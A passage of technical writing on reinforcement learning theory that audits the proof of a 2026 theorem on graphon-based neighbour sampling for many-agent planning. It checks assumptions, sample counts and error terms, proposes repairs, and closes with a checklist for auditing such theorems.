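The planner can estimate the first difference by running π̂ in the simulator, without assuming linearity. For total rewards between 0 and 10, the average over 10,000 runs is within 0.14 of V^π̂ with probability 95%. This shows whether the planner overestimated the value of its own policy. The second difference depends on the states that the optimal policy visits, and the planner doesn't know which states those are. In the tree, a planner that has never found the reward estimates a value of zero, and its test runs almost always confirm that estimate, although the optimal value is 1.

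## Auditing a published theorem: planning for many interacting agents

Even when the features fit the environment, the proof of a published guarantee can contain errors. The February 2026 theorem of Anand and colleagues for many interacting agents is a useful test case because it combines most of the tools described so far. Several steps of its continuous-state version, Theorem G.14, fail as written. Most can be repaired without changing the printed dependence on d and M, the number of simulator samples, but one modelling assumption rules out many of the intended applications.

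### Agents that sample their neighbours

In a warehouse with thousands of robots, each robot has its own state s and picks an action a, but its reward and next state also depend on g, a weighted distribution of the other robots' states. The weights come from a graphon, a symmetric function W(α,β) between 0 and 1 that gives the strength of interaction between agents at positions α and β. For vehicles on a road, W might decay with distance, so nearby vehicles count most.

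Computing g exactly requires a pass over all the agents. Instead, each agent draws κ neighbours with probabilities proportional to their weights and uses the distribution ĝ of their states to estimate g. The planner trains in a simulation with only κ + 1 agents. Anand et al. (2025), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that sampling k agents gives a policy loss of order 1/√k, regardless of population size. Using a graphon extends this approach to agents that influence one another unequally.

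For finite state sets, the 2026 paper proves a loss of order 1/√κ. The planner's table has an entry for every state, action and histogram of the neighbours' states and actions. With 5 states, 3 actions and κ = 8, there are 319,770 possible histograms. The proof bounds the total variation distance between g and ĝ by a union bound over all subsets of the state set. This argument fails for a continuum of states, because a distribution with a density is at total variation distance 1 from the empirical distribution of every finite sample, however large κ is.

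Theorem G.14 therefore treats the pair x = (s,g) as the state and assumes a linear MDP with d features. Write H for 1/(1−γ) and A for the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the policy loss from every x is at most the sum of four terms, up to constants and logarithms:

| Source of error | Printed term |
|---|---|
| Estimating g from κ neighbours | H³ √( (d + A + log(1/δ)) / κ ) |
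| Statistical error from M simulator samples | H² √( d log(N(η)/δ) / M ) |
| Resolution η of the feature net | H² η |
| Learned features, at most ε_rep from the true ones | H² ε_rep |

Since log N(η) is at most d log(3/η), the statistical term is of order dH²/√M.

### What the linear model implies for a crowd

In a large population, the random movements of individual agents average out, so the current g and the agents' actions almost determine the next g. But a deterministic environment with more than d distinct next states cannot be a linear MDP in d dimensions, and g can take infinitely many values.

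Anand and colleagues also assume that φ is linear in g, meaning that φ((s,g),a) is the average of a vector ψ(s,a,u) over neighbour states u drawn from g. The transition law is then linear in g too. Suppose half of a robot's neighbours are in the left aisle, half are in the right aisle, and all of them stay in their aisles. The split is still even at the next step, but the assumption implies that all the neighbours are in the left aisle with probability 1/2 and all are in the right aisle with probability 1/2. If the next g is a deterministic function of the current one, the assumption forces that function to be constant. The assumption suits agents that meet new neighbours at every step, but it does not suit a warehouse in which congestion persists, and increasing κ or M does not fix this.

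The next g also depends on the neighbours' actions. The finite-state part of the paper tracks these actions, but the continuous part drops them from the state. The transition law is therefore well defined only if the neighbours follow a fixed rule. V⋆ is then the value of the best response to that rule, which may differ from the best outcome for the team. The remaining checks assume the linear model.

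### The length of the weights

The proof bounds the length of the weight vector θ + γ∫V⋆dμ by H. This requires both θ and the vector of total variations of μ₁, …, μ_d to have length at most 1. The stated assumptions are weaker, since they bound θ and the vector of total masses μ(X) only by unspecified constants, which the proof then omits. Bounding the total masses is also not enough for signed measures, as the switch example showed.

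A limit of 1 rules out every problem in which the choice of action matters. Transition probabilities sum to 1, so ⟨φ(x,a), μ(X)⟩ = 1 for every state x and action a, and φ(x,a) has length at most 1. If μ(X) also had length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would force φ(x,a) = μ(X) for every state and action. All actions would then have the same reward and transition probabilities. The dial also violates the bound, since its optimal weights at γ = 0.9 have length 11.4 and H is 10.

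The change of coordinates from the section on boundedness repairs this step without a new assumption. It bounds the length of the weights by √d·H, so any term that depends on their length gains a factor of √d. The published neighbour-sampling term would then require d times as many neighbours, but a different argument avoids this increase.

### From one neighbourhood to all of them

The neighbour-sampling lemma, G.16, bounds the distance between the sampled feature vector and the true one. Its proof fixes one state-action pair and requires that when the average of the sampled neighbours' embedding vectors changes, the feature vector changes by no more than that average does. The paper cites a lemma about total variation to justify this condition, but that lemma does not imply it, so the condition has to be a separate assumption.

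Theorem G.14 then applies the bound to the supremum over all pairs, which does not follow. If a neighbourhood is split evenly between two states with different vectors ψ, all κ sampled neighbours are in the same state with probability 2^(1−κ), or 1/128 for κ = 8. With independent draws for infinitely many such neighbourhoods, this happens in at least one of them with probability 1, however large κ is. A covering net does not fix this, because the sampling errors are independent even for similar neighbourhoods.

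The paper's finite-state proof uses the performance difference lemma, under which the policy's loss is the expected discounted sum of the losses from its individual decisions. A bound on the expected loss at each state is therefore enough, and the proof does not need a supremum here.

The same method works for continuous states and gives a better result. Since φ is linear in g, so is Q⋆. The value Q⋆((s,g),a) is therefore the average, over neighbour states u drawn from g, of the value when all neighbours are in state u. An agent that uses ĝ replaces this average by a sample mean of κ numbers between 0 and H. The expected largest error over the A actions is at most H√(log(2A)/(2κ)). Acting greedily multiplies this by at most 2H, so sampling neighbours costs at most

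H² √( 2 log(2A) / κ ).

This holds when the agent draws new neighbours at every step, as the paper's execution algorithm does. New draws during training add no bias either, because the sampled feature vectors average to φ(x,a) and, in the proof, the simulation uses the same θ and μ as the real system.

The repaired term contains neither d nor M, and it has one fewer factor of H than the printed term. With d = 10, A = 5 and γ = 0.9, and ignoring constants and log(1/δ), reducing the printed term to 1 requires about 15 million neighbours, while the repaired term requires 46,000. If φ is not linear in g but satisfies the separate assumption above, the average sampled feature vector is still within 1/√κ of the true one at every state, and the loss is of order √d·H³/√κ.

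Anand and colleagues conclude that the policy approaches the optimum as κ approaches the number of agents. But each agent draws neighbours with replacement, so with equal weights, an agent that makes as many draws as it has neighbours still misses about 37% of those neighbours. The error depends on κ, not on the fraction of the population sampled. If the population is smaller than 46,000, the agent can compute g exactly instead of making 46,000 draws.

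### Value functions fitted to the same samples

The proof cites Lemma G.15 from the section on uniform bounds, a concentration bound for independent mean-zero vectors, to handle the statistical term. The proof does not specify which value function the planner is averaging. If that function comes from the same samples, the lemma does not apply.

The finite-state proof handles this correctly. It compares the estimated update with the exact one only at the simulation's optimal Q-function, which does not depend on the samples. It then uses a property that both updates share: each multiplies the difference between two Q-functions by at most γ. The estimated update has this property because a sample mean has non-negative weights that sum to 1.

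Regression weights can be negative. If their absolute values sum to at most L, the estimated update multiplies differences by up to γL. With anchors, L = 1 and the finite-state argument still applies. For interpolation on the dial, L = 1.25, so the argument works at γ = 0.5, where γL = 0.625, but not at γ = 0.9, where γL = 1.125. For a general G-optimal design, L can be as large as √d. The general fix is to cover the value functions as well.

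### A named planner and a count of samples

Theorem G.14 allows "any consistent linear evaluation/planning procedure". Consistency requires only that the error tend to zero as M grows, at any rate. A planner that discards all but √M of its samples is still consistent. With M = 10⁸, it keeps 10⁴ samples, and its error is about 100 times as large as if it had used all 10⁸.

The theorem therefore has to name a planner and specify where it samples. Least-squares regression on a G-optimal design is enough. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over a net of N_φ feature vectors and a net of N_V value functions limit its error at the net points to

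t = H √( d log(2 N_φ N_V / δ) / (2M) ).

Both log N_φ and log N_V are of order d up to a logarithmic factor, so t is of order dH/√M and the printed dependence on d and M still holds. For d = H = 10, δ = 0.05 and nets of resolution 10⁻⁸, covering the value functions takes about 2.2 times as many samples as covering the feature vectors alone.

This bound also resolves the ambiguity in M. In Lemma G.15, M is the number of noise vectors, each of which takes d simulator draws. If M is instead the number of draws, as the theorem suggests, the lemma gives only d^(3/2)/√M. The bound for the design gives d/√M, with M as the number of individual draws.

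To find the design, the planner has to maximise vᵀG⁻¹v over all neighbourhood distributions. Because the features are linear in g, every feature vector is an average of vectors for neighbourhoods in which all neighbours are in the same state. A convex function such as vᵀG⁻¹v has its maximum at one of these vectors, so the planner only has to search over its own state, one shared neighbour state and its action.

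### A missing power of the horizon

Lemma G.15 assumes noise between −1 and 1, but value functions range up to H. The finite-state lemma includes this factor of H and bounds the Q-function error by order H²/√m for m draws per table entry. The continuous version has only H/√M, without explanation. After the greedy step, the statistical term should therefore be dH³/√M instead of dH²/√M. For d = 10, γ = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, this raises the number of samples from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms.

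A better planner can more than make up for the missing factor. The variance-weighted algorithm of Kitamura and others needs d²H³/ε² samples for a loss of ε, or 10⁷ in this example. With that algorithm, the printed term is correct, and even larger than necessary, if the features are exact and ε is at most 1−γ.

The resolution term is also missing a factor of 2√d, since the theorem has η where the remainder in Lemma G.15 is 2η√d. This omission is harmless because η is arbitrary in the proof, and making it √d times smaller adds only ½d log d to the metric entropy.

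### Errors in learned features

The printed feature-error term, H²ε_rep, has no dimension factor and too few powers of H. In the neighbour-sampling part of the proof, an error in the feature vector produces a policy loss with three factors of H, one each from the length of the weights, the repeated updates and the greedy step. An error in a learned feature vector enters the Bellman update in the same way, so it should also produce three factors of H.

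The weights of an average PV can have length √d·H, so replacing φ by the learned features can cause a misfit of ε_rep·√d·H. Regression can then amplify this misfit by another factor of about √d. The corrected term is of order dH³ε_rep, and more samples do not reduce it while the features stay fixed. For d = 10, γ = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the feature error must be below 10⁻⁵, whereas 10⁻³ would suffice under the printed term.

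ε_rep can also be large for good features. If the learned features are −φ, a planner can represent exactly the same functions as with φ, yet ε_rep can be as large as 2. A better definition would measure the distance after the best invertible linear transformation of the learned features. The proof also has to allow for features that depend on the data, as the previous section explained. Anand and colleagues expect the feature error to vanish as M grows, but the theorem gives no rate.

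### The main text and the later version

The paper's main text presents the result as Theorem 4.6, which leaves out both the feature error and the powers of H. It holds with probability at least

1 − 1/(50κ) − 201/(100√κ).

This is negative for κ up to 4 and only about 29% for κ = 8, the number of neighbours in the paper's warehouse illustration. The appendix version, in which the user chooses δ, is more informative.

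A version for the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop followed in May 2026. In it, Anand and colleagues renumber the theorem as G.6 and the two lemmas as G.7 and G.8, but the bound and every step discussed here are unchanged.

The next table shows the effect of the repairs for d = 10, A = 5, γ = 0.9, κ = 10⁶, M = 10¹⁰ and ε_rep = 10⁻⁵. Policy losses cannot exceed 10 in this example.

| Source of error | Repaired term | Printed value | Repaired value |
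|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour sampling | H² √(2 log(2A)/κ) | 3.9 | 0.21 |
| Statistical error | dH³/√M | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Net resolution | Negligible for small η | H²η | 0 |
| Learned features | dH³ε_rep | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Except for the repaired neighbour term, these values omit constants and logarithms, which can matter. For instance, at M = 10⁹ the expression dH³/√M is 0.32, while the explicit bound on policy loss for the design is about 2.7.

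### A checklist for theorems of this kind

1. **Try the assumptions on the simplest case of the application.** Agents that never move are enough to expose the problem with a transition law that is linear in g.
2. **Check the parameter bounds on a small solved example.** Look for constants that appear in the assumptions but not in the result, and for bounds on total mass where the proof needs total variation.
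3. **Find out what the sample count measures.** It may be simulator draws, noise vectors, draws per state-action pair or whole episodes.
4. **Identify the value function in every concentration step.** If it depends on the samples, look for a cover, fresh samples or a comparison at a fixed function.
5. **Compare the order of "for all" and "with probability".** A bound that holds with high probability at each state may still fail somewhere with certainty.
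6. **Ask which algorithm attains the rate.** The theorem should name the planner and say where it samples.
7. **Count the powers of 1/(1−γ).** The range of the values, repeated updates and the greedy step can each contribute one, and a proof that has fewer should explain the saving.
8. **Follow each modelling error through the regression.** A misfit usually gains a factor of up to √d, and more samples do not remove it.
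9. **Put in numbers, with constants where they are known.** A bound above the largest possible loss guarantees nothing.
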